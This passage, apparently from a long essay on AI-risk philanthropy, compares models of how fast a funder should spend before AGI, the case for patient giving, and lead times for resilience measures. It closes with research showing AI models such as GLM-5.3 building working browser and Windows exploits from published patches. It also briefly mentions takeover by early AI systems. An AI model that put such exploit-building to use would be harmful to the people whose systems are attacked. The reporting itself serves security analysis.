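| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.85%) | 5% (+1.55%) |

The hard row is only approximate, since the text of the essay also gives 6 per cent for 2040 and both 6.5 and 9 per cent for 2050. Every rate is still well above what donors were then spending, which was at most 3 per cent. Cook and Corlouer got that ceiling by comparing the 80 million dollars that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021 with a sixth of the 17.8 billion dollars it had available. The best schedule usually did 5 to 15 per cent better than the simpler rule of spending each year exactly what the investments earn.

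A harder safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if AGI is likely to come later. This is probably because a hard problem needs a large total effort, and savings can grow enough to pay for it over two or three decades but not over eight years.

The size of the starting sum also changes the schedule. With 400 million dollars instead of 4 billion, the funder saves until there is enough to reach the steep part of the S-curve, while with 40 billion the funder spends toward it from the start. On the default inputs, U is 0.219 with 2 billion dollars, 0.317 with 4 billion and 0.668 with 40 billion. Adding 400 million to the 4 billion raises U to 0.332, so an extra 100 million adds roughly 0.4 percentage points.

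As expected, a higher discount rate or weaker diminishing returns speeds up spending, and slower growth in the funds slows it down. Cook and Corlouer also varied whether past research makes new research easier, by opening up problems that many people can work on at once, or harder, because everything comes to depend on a few difficult steps. To their surprise, spending is faster in both cases than when past research has no effect, and they couldn't explain why the second case speeds it up.

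Cook and Corlouer's model rarely supports saving for late AGI when AGI will probably come soon. The argument for doing so is that nobody can prepare in time if it comes soon. They found one example where saving was best, with an even chance of AGI by 2030, but it needed a 0.1 per cent chance of success in 2022, a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, and research that could easily substitute for influence. Spending fast when AGI is probably decades away makes sense if influence is essential and is quickly getting more expensive.

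All these rates assume that the funder has the right inputs. In November 2022 Cook added a run to his essay with Corlouer. He drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible and looked for the schedule that did best on average. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples. The fixed rate isn't far above the 3 per cent donors were spending, and the much-quoted 35 per cent applies only to someone who believes both that advanced AI will arrive early and that alignment is hard.

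### What a warning does to the schedule

In the runs in the table, AGI arrives without notice, and any money the funder still holds is useless. Cook and Corlouer then add the fire alarm. Spending 10 per cent of the money over the last six months before AGI raises U by 36 per cent, from 0.317 to about 0.43, and spending 20 per cent over the last year raises it by 56 per cent, to about 0.49. The funder spends at the same yearly rate during both alarms, so the longer alarm helps by giving more time.

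In this model, the best schedule spends more before the alarm than it would if there were no alarm, even though an alarm seems like a reason to save because it gives saved money a use at the end.

Cook and Corlouer suspected that an alarm has a similar effect to starting with more money. The last-minute work moves the funder from the flat bottom of the S-curve towards the steep part, where each extra unit of earlier preparation raises the chance of success more.

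Another cause may be the inputs for the alarm period. Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy little research at the last minute, because only a few experts, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the necessary access. They therefore gave research spending an exponent of 0.05 in that period, instead of 0.3. Doubling spending then yields only 3.5 per cent more research, while doubling the stock of earlier research makes last-minute research 23 per cent more productive. With those inputs, a funder should build up a lot of research before the alarm and needs only a modest cash reserve.

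Cook's run with random inputs supports this explanation. In that run he assumed that spending had the same returns after the alarm as before it, and he expected that the best spending rates would have been higher without the alarm. So an alarm is a reason to save more when late spending achieves as much as early spending. Whether a warning period favours saving therefore depends on what money can achieve during it, which was a guess in 2022.

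The 36 and 56 per cent gains also rest on a formula with a mistake in it. The economist Philip Trammell noticed that the value of spending during the alarm, compared with spending before it, depends on the unit of money. Leaving aside the effect of existing research, spending of 100 million dollars a year, counted in millions, yields 100^0.3 = 4.0 before the alarm and 100^0.05 = 1.3 during it. Counted in billions, the same spending yields 0.1^0.3 = 0.5 before and 0.1^0.05 = 0.9 during, which makes late spending look better than early spending. Cook replied that the main results contain no alarm, so the mistake doesn't affect them. He later called the way they had modelled the alarm "subtly problematic" and wrote that he hadn't recomputed the results. The direction of the finding may survive a correction, but the percentages are too unreliable to plan around.

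### Inputs from October 2022

The model has about 40 inputs that a user can set. Cook supplied the default values for Cook and Corlouer's essay and wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

The estimate of available money went out of date fastest. Cook and Corlouer counted 32.3 billion dollars in total and assumed that about 15 per cent was for AI risk, which gave them at least 4 billion. The total included 17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, based on Forbes's valuation of his fortune on 6 October 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after the essay appeared on 24 October. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the total is 15.3 billion, and 15 per cent of that is 2.3 billion.

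The estimated growth rate also depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune. Cook and Corlouer assumed the total was 10 billion dollars in 2015 and calculated that it had grown by 21 per cent a year. The rate over the seven years to 2022 is closer to 18 per cent, or about 6 per cent without his fortune. Less money and slower growth both lower the best spending rate in the model. But Cook and Corlouer had also tested growth of 5 per cent, and the best rate was still higher than what donors were spending.

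Another slip is in the estimate of how fast research goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, but they converted this to a yearly rate by dividing by 38 years instead of 28. The correct range is a loss of about 4 to 16 per cent a year, so the model's 3 per cent is too low even by their own guess. If research goes out of date faster, that would probably favour spending closer to AGI's arrival.

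They thought the model's biggest weakness was its assumption that nobody outside the funder's control does any research. That was a fair approximation when the field was tiny, but it is a poor one now that large conferences publish many more safety papers. If outsiders do most of the research, the funder's schedule matters much less.

The model also treats progress in AI and progress in safety research as separate, so better AI never makes research cheaper. Cook and Corlouer suggested that a user who expects to have very capable AI tools near the end can account for this by setting high returns to research during the alarm, which would mean replacing the exponent of 0.05 with a much larger one. Cook wrote that if there turn out to be many good ways to spend money after an alarm, the rates in the main results are probably too high.

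Newer models connect the two kinds of progress but are about AI developers instead of donors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the developer uses the same computing power to build safety knowledge and advance its AI, and doesn't know how productive the safety work will be. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines who should pay for safety research's computing power, and when.

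Some forecasters have changed their AGI dates more than others. Cook and Corlouer noted that Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. A funder who shares Ord's median of 2038 would still use the middle column of the table and, in the medium case, spend about $12 million of a $100 million budget in the first year. One who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast would use the 2030 column and spend $30 million.

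### Peak effort after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer built a second model to check the first. The funder has a single growing stock of skills, people, trust and money, and can use up some of it each year on work that helps at once but soon loses its value, which they call "crunching". The stock grows by 40 per cent a year at first, slowing towards 20. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050, the best schedule crunches no more than about 3 per cent of the stock a year in the early period. If it has an even chance of arriving by 2030, the figure is 5 to 10 per cent. This fits Ord's advice to spend the early years on growth.

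In every run, though, the heaviest crunching begins after the most likely year for AGI. The curve that Cook and Corlouer used for arrival dates has a long tail, which makes this result less odd than it sounds, although one forum commenter wondered whether it refuted the model. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance by 2060, the most likely year on that curve is about 2027, and the chance that AGI arrives before then is only about 13 per cent. A funder who waits until then is still early in most cases.

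Another problem with the same curve is that it gives almost no chance of AGI in the first few years, whatever the median. Cook and Corlouer accepted that a forecast with a meaningful chance of AGI in those years would call for more spending at the start.

### What it is worth to know the date

If the best spending rate depends so much on the arrival date, better forecasts should be worth money. To estimate how much, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found the best schedule for each of two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one based on Metaculus with a median of 2039. He then calculated how much a funder loses by following the schedule for one forecast when the other is true.

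According to Cook's summary, U rises by 40 per cent when a funder who was nearly certain of the later date switches to the earlier one, and by 20 per cent when a funder switches the other way. His detailed results differ, with gains of 20 and 35 per cent in the main model and 18 and 45 per cent in the model with crunching. In his commentary on them, the larger gains also go to people who were wrongly confident of an early date, the reverse of his summary. In both versions, being confidently wrong loses something like a fifth to two-fifths of the achievable result.

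A funder whose confidence shifts by less than 10 percentage points from one forecast to the other gains almost nothing, and even a move from 40 to 60 per cent barely matters. A funder who is already torn between the dates therefore has little reason to pay for another forecast before choosing a budget, while one who is sure has more to gain from checking. Cook added that donors in 2022 were spending less than even the later date warranted, so spending more made sense whichever forecast was right.

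### Timing without a choice of measures

In Cook and Corlouer's model, neither research nor influence includes vaccines, stockpiles or patched software. The model therefore bears on when to spend, not what to fund. It also has no lead times, since money becomes research as soon as the funder spends it.

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, which grew out of the same project, comes closer to modelling a choice between measures. It concerns donors to global health and animal welfare, who can fund fast measures, such as pain relief, or slow ones, such as schooling, whose benefits accumulate over years. The model assumes that AGI cuts those benefits off. In the worked example, the best fast measure does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year but, ignoring AGI, only a quarter as much in the long run. Moving the median AGI date from 2040 to 2030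 shifts spending towards the fast measures. The model also includes a 50 per cent chance of a year's notice of AGI, in which case all the remaining money goes to fast measures that year.

A funder of resilience faces a slightly different choice, because schooling in that model starts to do good in the first year, while a vaccine plant does no good until it opens.

### When money keeps its value

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) assumes that money is still worth something after AGI arrives. In its model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Both the arrival date and the amount of research needed are uncertain. If the research is insufficient when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If it is sufficient, the donors get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money.

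If the median date for AGI is around 2050, spending peaks at about 3 per cent of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the donors spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 per cent a year. If it is ten years away, they spend 5 per cent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that. Spending does not exceed 5 per cent in any case. In an earlier version of the model, which gave leftover money no value, the donors spent a much larger share of their capital each decade, and in some conditions all of it. So part of the gap between Dickens's 5 per cent and Cook and Corlouer's 35 per cent comes from their different assumptions about the world after AGI.

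Cook has since defended his side of this in reply to *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, in which a biologist posting as ScienceMon (2025) asked whether to give faster. Cook said capital would probably be useless after AGI, because he thought the most likely outcome was human extinction or disempowerment and that even good outcomes would look very strange. Another commenter thought AI might make human labour nearly worthless and capital more important, leaving billions of people in need of help. Both views are guesses, but money saved for the second case can't also be spent on preventing a catastrophe, so a funder whose only aim is to lower the risk should side with Cook.

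Dickens's ten-year steps are now a serious limitation. With one decision per decade, his model can't distinguish spending in 2026 from spending in 2029, which is the choice that matters if the danger is a few years away. He also assumed that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. In reply to a commenter, he applied the model to people instead of money, with recruitment that grows the workforce by 20 per cent a year. The best plan was to do nothing but recruit until the median date of 2050, though he wasn't sure he had modelled it correctly.

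*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* gives a simpler rule that sets spending year by year. It assumes that a donor who knew when AGI would arrive would give the same amount every year until then. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, the donor splits the money evenly between a five-year plan and a ten-year plan. The first plan pays out 10 per cent of the total each year and the second pays out 5 per cent, so the donor gives 15 per cent a year for the first five years and 5 per cent a year for the next five. With a full range of dates and a median of seven years, the donor gives about 20 per cent in the first year and less each year after that. The funder with 100 million dollars would spend about 20 million in the first year and then recalculate, since another year without AGI changes the odds.

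The rule leaves out investment returns. Its author expects about 5 per cent a year after inflation, which would change the schedule very little. A commenter thought 50 to 100 per cent a year was reasonable for funds that bet on AI, citing their recent record. The author answered that strong results over three to five years tend not to last. At 50 per cent, a dollar invested for one year would pay for 50 per cent more work, and spending equal amounts each year would no longer be a sensible starting point.

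## The case for holding most of the money until AI can do the work

People were investing money to give away later long before the debate about AI. Benjamin Franklin left 1,000 pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia, on condition that the cities invest the money and spend it only 200 years after his death. In 1990 Boston received 5 million dollars and Philadelphia 2.3 million. Because both started with the same sum on the same terms, much of the gap presumably came from how each city managed the money. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give*, a 2020 report by Sjir Hoeijmakers, uses the bequests as an early example of what people now call patient philanthropy.

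### Why patience pays

Most people prefer a benefit now to an equal benefit later, although economists disagree about how strongly. People who want money now therefore pay those who will wait for it, through interest or a share of profits. A funder who cares as much about the people of 2050 as about those of 2026 can earn this return without minding the wait. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, an interview with the economist, opens with the example of 1,000 dollars growing at 5 per cent a year to about 17 million in 200 years.

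A second reason to wait is that other donors are impatient. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, considers a philanthropist who, alongside others, funds a public good, something that benefits everyone whoever pays for it, such as a lower risk of catastrophe. How fast the patient donor spends affects how fast the others spend. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in a variety of circumstances patient funders invest everything and spend nothing for long periods. One explanation is that impatient donors are already paying for the good, so extra money would partly replace theirs. Once they have spent their funds, the same money adds more.

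Founders Pledge tried to put numbers on the gain. Its example is an invented donor called Mary, who has 1 million dollars and can give it now or put it in share index funds for ten years. The value of waiting, compared with giving now, is a product of three factors:

- how much the money grows;
- how much of it still goes to high-impact causes in ten years;
- how much better or worse the best available grants are by then.

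The result was a 70 per cent chance that Mary does more good by waiting. On average she does nine times as much good, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times. Index funds have typically only doubled money in a decade, before inflation, so most of the ninefold average comes from better grants. Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed expected donors to learn a lot in ten years, and many saw a real chance that the best grants would become more than ten times as cost-effective. This is Ord's nearsightedness argument applied to money. The case for waiting was weaker in better-studied fields. For helping people alive today, waiting did 2.1 times as much good on average, with only an even chance that it was better. The experts were not unanimous, and Founders Pledge noted limits in its survey's method and sample.

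The calculation left out grants that work like investments, such as persuading other people to save and give. Founders Pledge thought these could match or beat the return on shares. The calculation also assumed that Mary would spend the money in exactly ten years, whereas a real donor can wait for an unusually good opportunity, a strategy the report calls "watch then pounce". The advice was for individual donors and becomes less reliable above about 100 million dollars, because a budget that large has diminishing returns within a single year. Hoeijmakers later led efforts to create a Patient Philanthropy Fund, according to the Founders Pledge profile *Sjir Hoeijmakers*.

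### How much to spend each year

Patience doesn't mean that a funder never spends anything. For one funder who faces a steady return and steady diminishing returns, there is a standard result for the share of the fund to spend each year. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces it to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928 and credits this version to Trammell:

s = r − (r − d)/e.

Here s is the share, r is the yearly return on the money and d is the discount rate. The last term, e, measures how quickly returns diminish. When yearly spending rises by 1 per cent, the value of the last dollar falls by e per cent. With e = 1, doubling yearly spending halves the value of the last dollar, which is Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule again.

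The formula follows from the condition that, on the best schedule, the funder gains nothing by moving a dollar from one year to the next. A dollar held for a year grows by r, but results a year later are worth less by d. Spending will also have grown by some rate g, which lowers the value of the last dollar spent by e × g. These effects balance when r = d + e × g, so spending should grow at the rate g = (r − d)/e. If the funder spends a constant share s of the fund each year, the fund and yearly spending both grow at r − s. Setting r − s equal to (r − d)/e gives the formula.

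When e = 1, the return cancels out and the share equals d. Suppose the funder with 100 million dollars sets d at 0.5 per cent, to allow for the small yearly chance that a disaster, a government or a careless successor makes the money useless. The funder then spends 500,000 dollars in the first year. If the rest earns 5 per cent, the fund grows to about 157 million dollars in ten years.

Adding a 10 per cent chance each year that AI arrives and makes the money useless raises both the discount rate and the share spent each year to 10.5 per cent. The funder spends 10.5 million dollars in the first year and has about 58 million left after ten years without AI. A yearly chance of 10 per cent means an even chance of AI within about seven years. Ord's median of 2038 corresponds to a yearly chance of nearly 6 per cent and a share of a little over 6 per cent. The forecast that Ord attributes to Kokotajlo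 corresponds to a yearly chance of about 15 per cent.

The strength of diminishing returns matters as well, and so does the return on the money once e is not exactly 1:

| Strength of diminishing returns (e) | Return 5%, d = 0.5% | Return 5%, d = 10.5% | Return 50%, d = 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | always wait | 12.9% | always wait |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 2.75% | 7.75% | 30.25% |

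"Always wait" marks the cases where the formula gives a negative share. In these cases, held money gains value faster than diminishing returns and risk reduce it, so there is never a good time to spend it. A high return on held money has opposite effects at the top and bottom of the table. When the benefits of spending diminish slowly, a high return is a reason to wait, because later spending can absorb the larger sum. When they diminish quickly, a funder who expects to be very rich in five years should spend more now, because the extra money will do little good later.

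If Mary's calculation includes the same 10 per cent yearly chance of AI, there is a 35 per cent chance that her money is still useful after ten years. Her average gain from waiting falls from nine times to about three times, and her chance of doing better by waiting falls from 70 per cent to about 24 per cent. Waiting is still better on average because of a few very good outcomes, which depend on how much donors learn.

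All these reductions come from the assumption that AI makes money useless when it arrives. If there is only an even chance of that, the 10 per cent risk counts as 5 per cent, and the funder with e = 1 spends 5.5 per cent a year. If money stays useful, the risk no longer counts and the funder again spends 0.5 per cent. A funder with short timelines therefore needs to estimate how useful money will be after AI arrives.

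### AGI as a start rather than a deadline

MacAskill and Davidson would hold most of the money until the intelligence explosion because they deny that AGI is a hard deadline for spending. They made this case in an informal discussion about early research, in an episode that Forethought's *Follow our research* dates to 30 July 2026. Forethought's list of MacAskill's articles, *William MacAskill*, includes no paper that makes the argument. The case has therefore had much less scrutiny than the models of Cook and Corlouer, whose equations anyone can check.

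In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a series of problems over several years, including new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, claims to resources in space, and the rights of digital minds. They reject the view that everything depends on whether the first AGI is aligned. If they are right, a funder will still have decisions to influence after AI matches human researchers, and more of them per year than before.

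In Cook and Corlouer's model, the success or failure of AGI is settled on the day it arrives, so later spending can't change the outcome. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment under a copy of Manifund's reply, defends a similar assumption. He thinks that by then either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be abundant. Money spent that late would do little in any of these cases.

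Part of the disagreement may be about what the money is for. Another commenter on Manifund's reply suggests that MacAskill thinks the future could vary so widely in value if humanity survives that steering towards the best futures matters more than preventing extinction. MacAskill's series *Better Futures* takes up that aim, and Forethought's *Our research* describes it as an approach that complements the prevention of near-term catastrophes. Someone with that goal loses less by holding money, since much of the steering happens after AGI. A funder whose only aim is to lower the risk of catastrophe has to give more weight to the dangers that come first, such as a takeover by the earliest powerful systems, because money held past that point can't help prevent them.

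This funder's case for holding money is strongest in a gradual takeoff, because the years of fast AI progress may include several dangerous steps and the funder could respond to each one.

### Returns of ten or a hundred times

MacAskill and Davidson say that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum. Their reason is that markets don't seem to have priced in what AI will do. If AI is about to take over a large share of the world's work, the companies that supply it should earn far more than their share prices imply, and investors who buy before prices adjust would gain the difference.

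A tenfold gain requires a return of about 58 per cent a year over five years, or about 115 per cent a year over three. A hundredfold gain over five years requires about 150 per cent a year, compared with Cook and Corlouer's long-run figure of 8.5 per cent. A commenter on Manifund's reply said that people who could find such returns so easily should start a trading firm to compete with Jane Street. The objection has some force, because the argument only works if a funder is right about AI where professional investors are wrong. Investors have misjudged new technologies before, so the claim could still be true, but the objection is a reason to treat the tenfold figure as a bet.

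The expected return can also be far from the typical one. A bet with a one in ten chance of a hundredfold gain, and a total loss otherwise, has an expected return of ten times the stake, but nine in ten funders who took it would have nothing left to spend. If returns to spending diminish, the one funder with a hundred times the money won't make up for the other nine. A funder can reduce this problem by holding shares in many companies, although the shares would probably rise and fall together if progress in AI drives their prices.

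Shares in AI companies should do best if AI advances quickly, which is also when the funder would need money soonest. If progress stalls, the shares may do badly, but the funder would also have less danger to guard against.

### Buying workers instead of hiring them

High investment returns help only if a funder can spend the proceeds well. MacAskill and Davidson argue that hiring will stop being a bottleneck once AI can fully replace human workers, because an organisation could then turn money into work by renting more computing time. In the formula, returns to later spending would then diminish more slowly, which makes a high investment return a reason to wait. The case for waiting therefore depends on both high investment returns and an end to the hiring bottleneck. If hiring stays hard, a billion dollars in 2030 may achieve little more than a hundred million.

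*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how large the supply of AI workers could be. Its estimate of growth has two parts. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together they allow the number of AI workers at a given level to grow 25 times a year, while human research effort grows by around 4 per cent. If the trend lasts until AI research effort equals human research effort, total research effort would be about 13 times as large one year later, because

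(25 + 1.04) / 2 ≈ 13.

This ignores any improvement in the quality of the AI workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most.

For a funder who waits, the falling cost of AI work compounds with investment returns. Suppose AI workers of the right quality exist in 2029 and their price then falls tenfold in a year. If the funder's money grew tenfold by 2029, then a year later it could buy a hundred times as much work as the original sum would have bought at 2029 prices. But everyone else could buy at the same prices, including companies trying to make AI more powerful, so the funder would need to spend on work that those buyers neglect.

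Forethought's outline of the conversation calls this "differential intellectual development", which means directing AI researchers towards fields that make the world safer or wiser before other fields. The suggestions include defence against biological threats, information security and interpretability, as well as subjects that need only thought, such as population ethics (how to value futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). The list includes both alignment research and resilience, so the argument is about timing and favours neither one. It is strongest for work that consists of thinking or programming, and weaker for slow construction, such as building a vaccine plant. The whole plan is worth much less to this funder if AI labour can't be trusted with alignment research, which is a separate question.

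### Bargains while institutions lag

MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains". As AI makes thinking cheap, goods and services that depend mostly on thinking become cheap too, while land, raw materials and permissions become relatively expensive. Large institutions keep using their old budgets, prices and rules for a while, so a funder who adapts faster can get remarkable results for little money.

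In their conversation, MacAskill and Davidson give the patent system as an example of a rule they think would stop making sense. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly as a reward for expensive research. If AI can find a new drug cheaply, a monopoly lasting years is a large reward for a small effort, and patients pay high prices in the meantime. A funder could pay for thousands of AI-designed drug candidates and publish them all, so that any manufacturer could make the ones that pass their trials. Late money could also widen access to advice. MacAskill and Davidson worry that only a small elite might have superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advisers, and they discuss how to avoid this.

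To profit from the lag, the funder must decide quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speed-up in technology to a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, a foundation that takes six months to approve a grant would see as much technical change between application and payment as now happens in five years. Its staff would have to work out which bargains are real amid that change. Funders who have already set up fast ways of deciding are best placed to get the bargains, but setting those up costs money before the intelligence explosion.

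### What is left to spend now

In the conversation, MacAskill still supports some giving before AGI. Manifund quotes him as saying that present opportunities are worth funding, up to perhaps "hundreds of millions per year". He also says that spending which lets a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time will often look better than both ordinary giving and investing. Field-building and the fast ways of deciding on grants could both qualify.

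At the 5 per cent in MacAskill's draft, as Manifund reported it, the funder with 100 million dollars would spend 5 million by the end of 2029, or roughly one and a half million a year. Under the best schedule in Cook and Corlouer's medium case for someone who expects AGI around 2040, the funder would spend eight times that in the first year.

A simplified version of the earlier formula shows what a 5 per cent share requires. Suppose the funder divides the money between two periods, now and the intelligence explosion, and each follows the 1/x rule. Let the first matter with weight a and the second with weight b, and let held money grow R times. With x as the percentage spent now, the total value is

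a ln x + b ln(R(100 − x)).

Since ln(R(100 − x)) equals ln R + ln(100 − x), R adds the same amount whatever the funder does, so the best x is 100a/(a + b) whether the money grows twofold or a hundredfold. Cheaper labour in the second period cancels out in the same way. For the best early share to be 5 per cent, b must be 19 times a, meaning that success in the later period must matter 19 times as much, after allowing for the chance that the money is useless by then. Otherwise, the returns to late spending must diminish more slowly than the 1/x rule implies, as they would if the hiring bottleneck ended. A funder who doubts that AI will replace human workers in this work therefore has to believe that the later stakes are very high to justify spending only 5 per cent early.

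The share probably also depends on the size of the fund. Suppose present opportunities in the whole field can absorb 300 million dollars a year. That is about 1 billion by the end of 2029, or 5 per cent of a 20 billion dollar fortune, and someone that rich may have nowhere good to put more. A funder with 100 million could spend all of it on those opportunities without coming close to exhausting them, which would explain why MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. In 2020, Founders Pledge thought the opposite, that the advice to invest was least reliable for donors above 100 million dollars. The two views rest on different reasons for waiting. Mary's money was too small to exhaust the good grants in any year, so she could wait for better ones and spend everything when they came, whereas MacAskill's large donor waits because the good grants of 2026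 run out.

Forethought's outline also lists objections that apply to large donors. New money from other donors may crowd out a late gift. A richer world may also leave philanthropists with worse opportunities, since governments and private buyers could pay for more themselves. Spending too much too fast can attract people who are after the money and distort a field. The plan to give away most of a fortune within a few years looks especially vulnerable to these last two problems.

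### Value drift and binding the money

Value drift is a gradual change in what someone cares about, and it may lead them to spend saved money in ways their earlier self would not have chosen. A donor who promises to give in 2030 may by then have a family, expensive tastes or a new political cause. If the fund has grown a hundredfold, the temptation to spend it on other things has grown too. In the formula, drift counts as a yearly risk like any other, so a 5 per cent chance each year that the money goes elsewhere adds 5 percentage points to the discount rate. Over three years, that reduces the expected good by about 14 per cent. This loss is small compared with a tenfold return, but large compared with the 16 per cent that ordinary shares might earn over three years at 5 per cent a year.

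MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways for donors to bind their future selves, such as irrevocably handing control of the money to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose. Founders Pledge proposed two similar protections for its long-term fund in 2020. The fund would be legally required to give its money to charity, and it would be legally separate from Founders Pledge, so that it could not lose its money to trouble at the parent organisation. Founders Pledge judged that, with such rules in place, persistence was the least influential of its three factors.

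A duty to give to charity is easy to enforce, but a fund that switched from AI safety to opera houses would still comply. A narrower constitution guards against that, but if it is written in 2026 and names particular threats, methods or organisations, it stops the trustees from using what they learn by 2029, and learning more is the reason to wait. A constitution can instead set the aim of reducing the risk of catastrophe and leave the means open, although trustees with that much freedom can also drift from the original purpose.

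A more unusual way to bind the money is to let AI manage it. In remarks that Manifund quotes, MacAskill mentioned that a donor might let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. The foundation would then act quickly, and it might avoid the human kind of drift. But this assumes that people have already solved the problem the fund is meant to help with, at least well enough to trust an AI with a great deal of money.

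### What more thinking cannot speed up

MacAskill worries that learning to give well takes calendar time. For example, a funder might make a grant, see after a year that the organisation hired badly, change the terms of the next grant, and wait another year to see whether that helped. Three such rounds fit between late 2026 and late 2029. A million AI workers could analyse the results of each round in an afternoon, but they could not start the second round before the first had finished.

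This is a stronger argument against starting late than against starting small. A funder who makes ten grants of 200,000 dollars a year spends 2 million, close to the draft's 5 per cent, and can learn a good deal about which kinds of project succeed. But a funder who has never given an organisation 20 million dollars doesn't know what happens when it receives that much, and would have to find out during the intelligence explosion.

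Some work also has to happen beforehand for reasons unrelated to learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people cannot leave every problem to later AI. Some dangers will come before an aligned superintelligence can help with them. Some remedies are possible only in advance, such as agreements to share power after AGI, which are presumably easier to reach while no one knows who will hold that power. Slow institutions need years to change. The paper's proposals for the present include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, removing rules that keep governments from using advanced AI, and building AI tools for better collective decisions.

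## The case for resilience, and which measures can wait

A funder can have good reason to hold money for resilience without expecting tenfold investment returns. Nobody in 2026 knows whether the first disaster that somebody causes with AI will be an engineered virus, a long power cut or something no expert has listed, and people will probably know more in 2029. Many defences also work whatever the cause. A mask filters both natural viruses and those a terrorist designed with an AI model, and a hospital generator runs whether a storm or a hacker cut the power. Some defences also take little time to set up. A funder who accepts all this would keep the whole 100 million dollars until the threat is clear and then buy the defences that fit it.

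These reasons support different measures, though. If a mask works against any virus, knowing which virus is coming hardly helps, and a funder who waits to buy masks gains little except interest. Better knowledge is worth waiting for when a defence fits only one threat, as a vaccine or a software patch does, but only if the defence is quick to make. The measures that meet both conditions suit delay best, and how many exist depends on lead times.

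### What some measures took

| Lead time | Measure | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Patching PHP on one company's 1,200 servers | 3 hours for current versions, over a day for the oldest | staff time, short outages |
| Days to weeks | Holding back the weights of the AI model GLM-5.3 | 2 weeks | a later release |
| Months | 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, 2020 | about 5 months | 489 million dollars |
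| Months | First Covid-19 vaccine, from published genome to authorisation | 326 days | over 10 billion dollars from the US government alone |
| Months | 100 Days Mission, same span for the next pandemic | 100 days (target) | 3.5 billion dollars sought for 2022–26 |
| Years | Flu vaccine plant in Holly Springs, North Carolina | about 5 years from contract to full licence | 487 million dollars of public money |
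| Years | One large power transformer, ordered in 2025 | over 2 years | several million dollars |

### Patches and restrictions

The PHP figure comes from the hosting company Webglobe, whose technical director gave his account in Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. A large share of the world's websites run on PHP, a programming language. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, working with an AI model, found two critical flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a server. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* recounts that PHP's developers rushed out a fix on 21 October because the details had leaked.

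Most of the internet patched more slowly than Webglobe. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* gives counts from Censys, which scans the internet. Of about 42.3 million vulnerable services, 9.9 million (23 per cent) had moved to a safe version after just under a week. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) adds that about 4.3 million services a day were patched for two days, but the rate fell to about 346,000 a day by the end of the week. The counts rely on the version number that each server reports, which is often wrong, so the true share of safe services may be higher.

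The bigger obstacle was old software. About 24 million services ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the developers offered at most corrected source code, not a finished release. An update alone could fix only 8.8 million of the vulnerable services. Patching therefore takes hours for an owner who has kept the software current, and months or longer for one who must first rebuild a website around a newer version.

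Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because the corrected code reveals where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model received only what was public on the day of each Firefox release, including fixes that had not yet reached users. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, though setup and testing had first cost over $100,000. The latest attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, has since patched. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

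Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, faster than almost any other software but still slower than the attack. Keeping source code secret gives only partial protection. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model built 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

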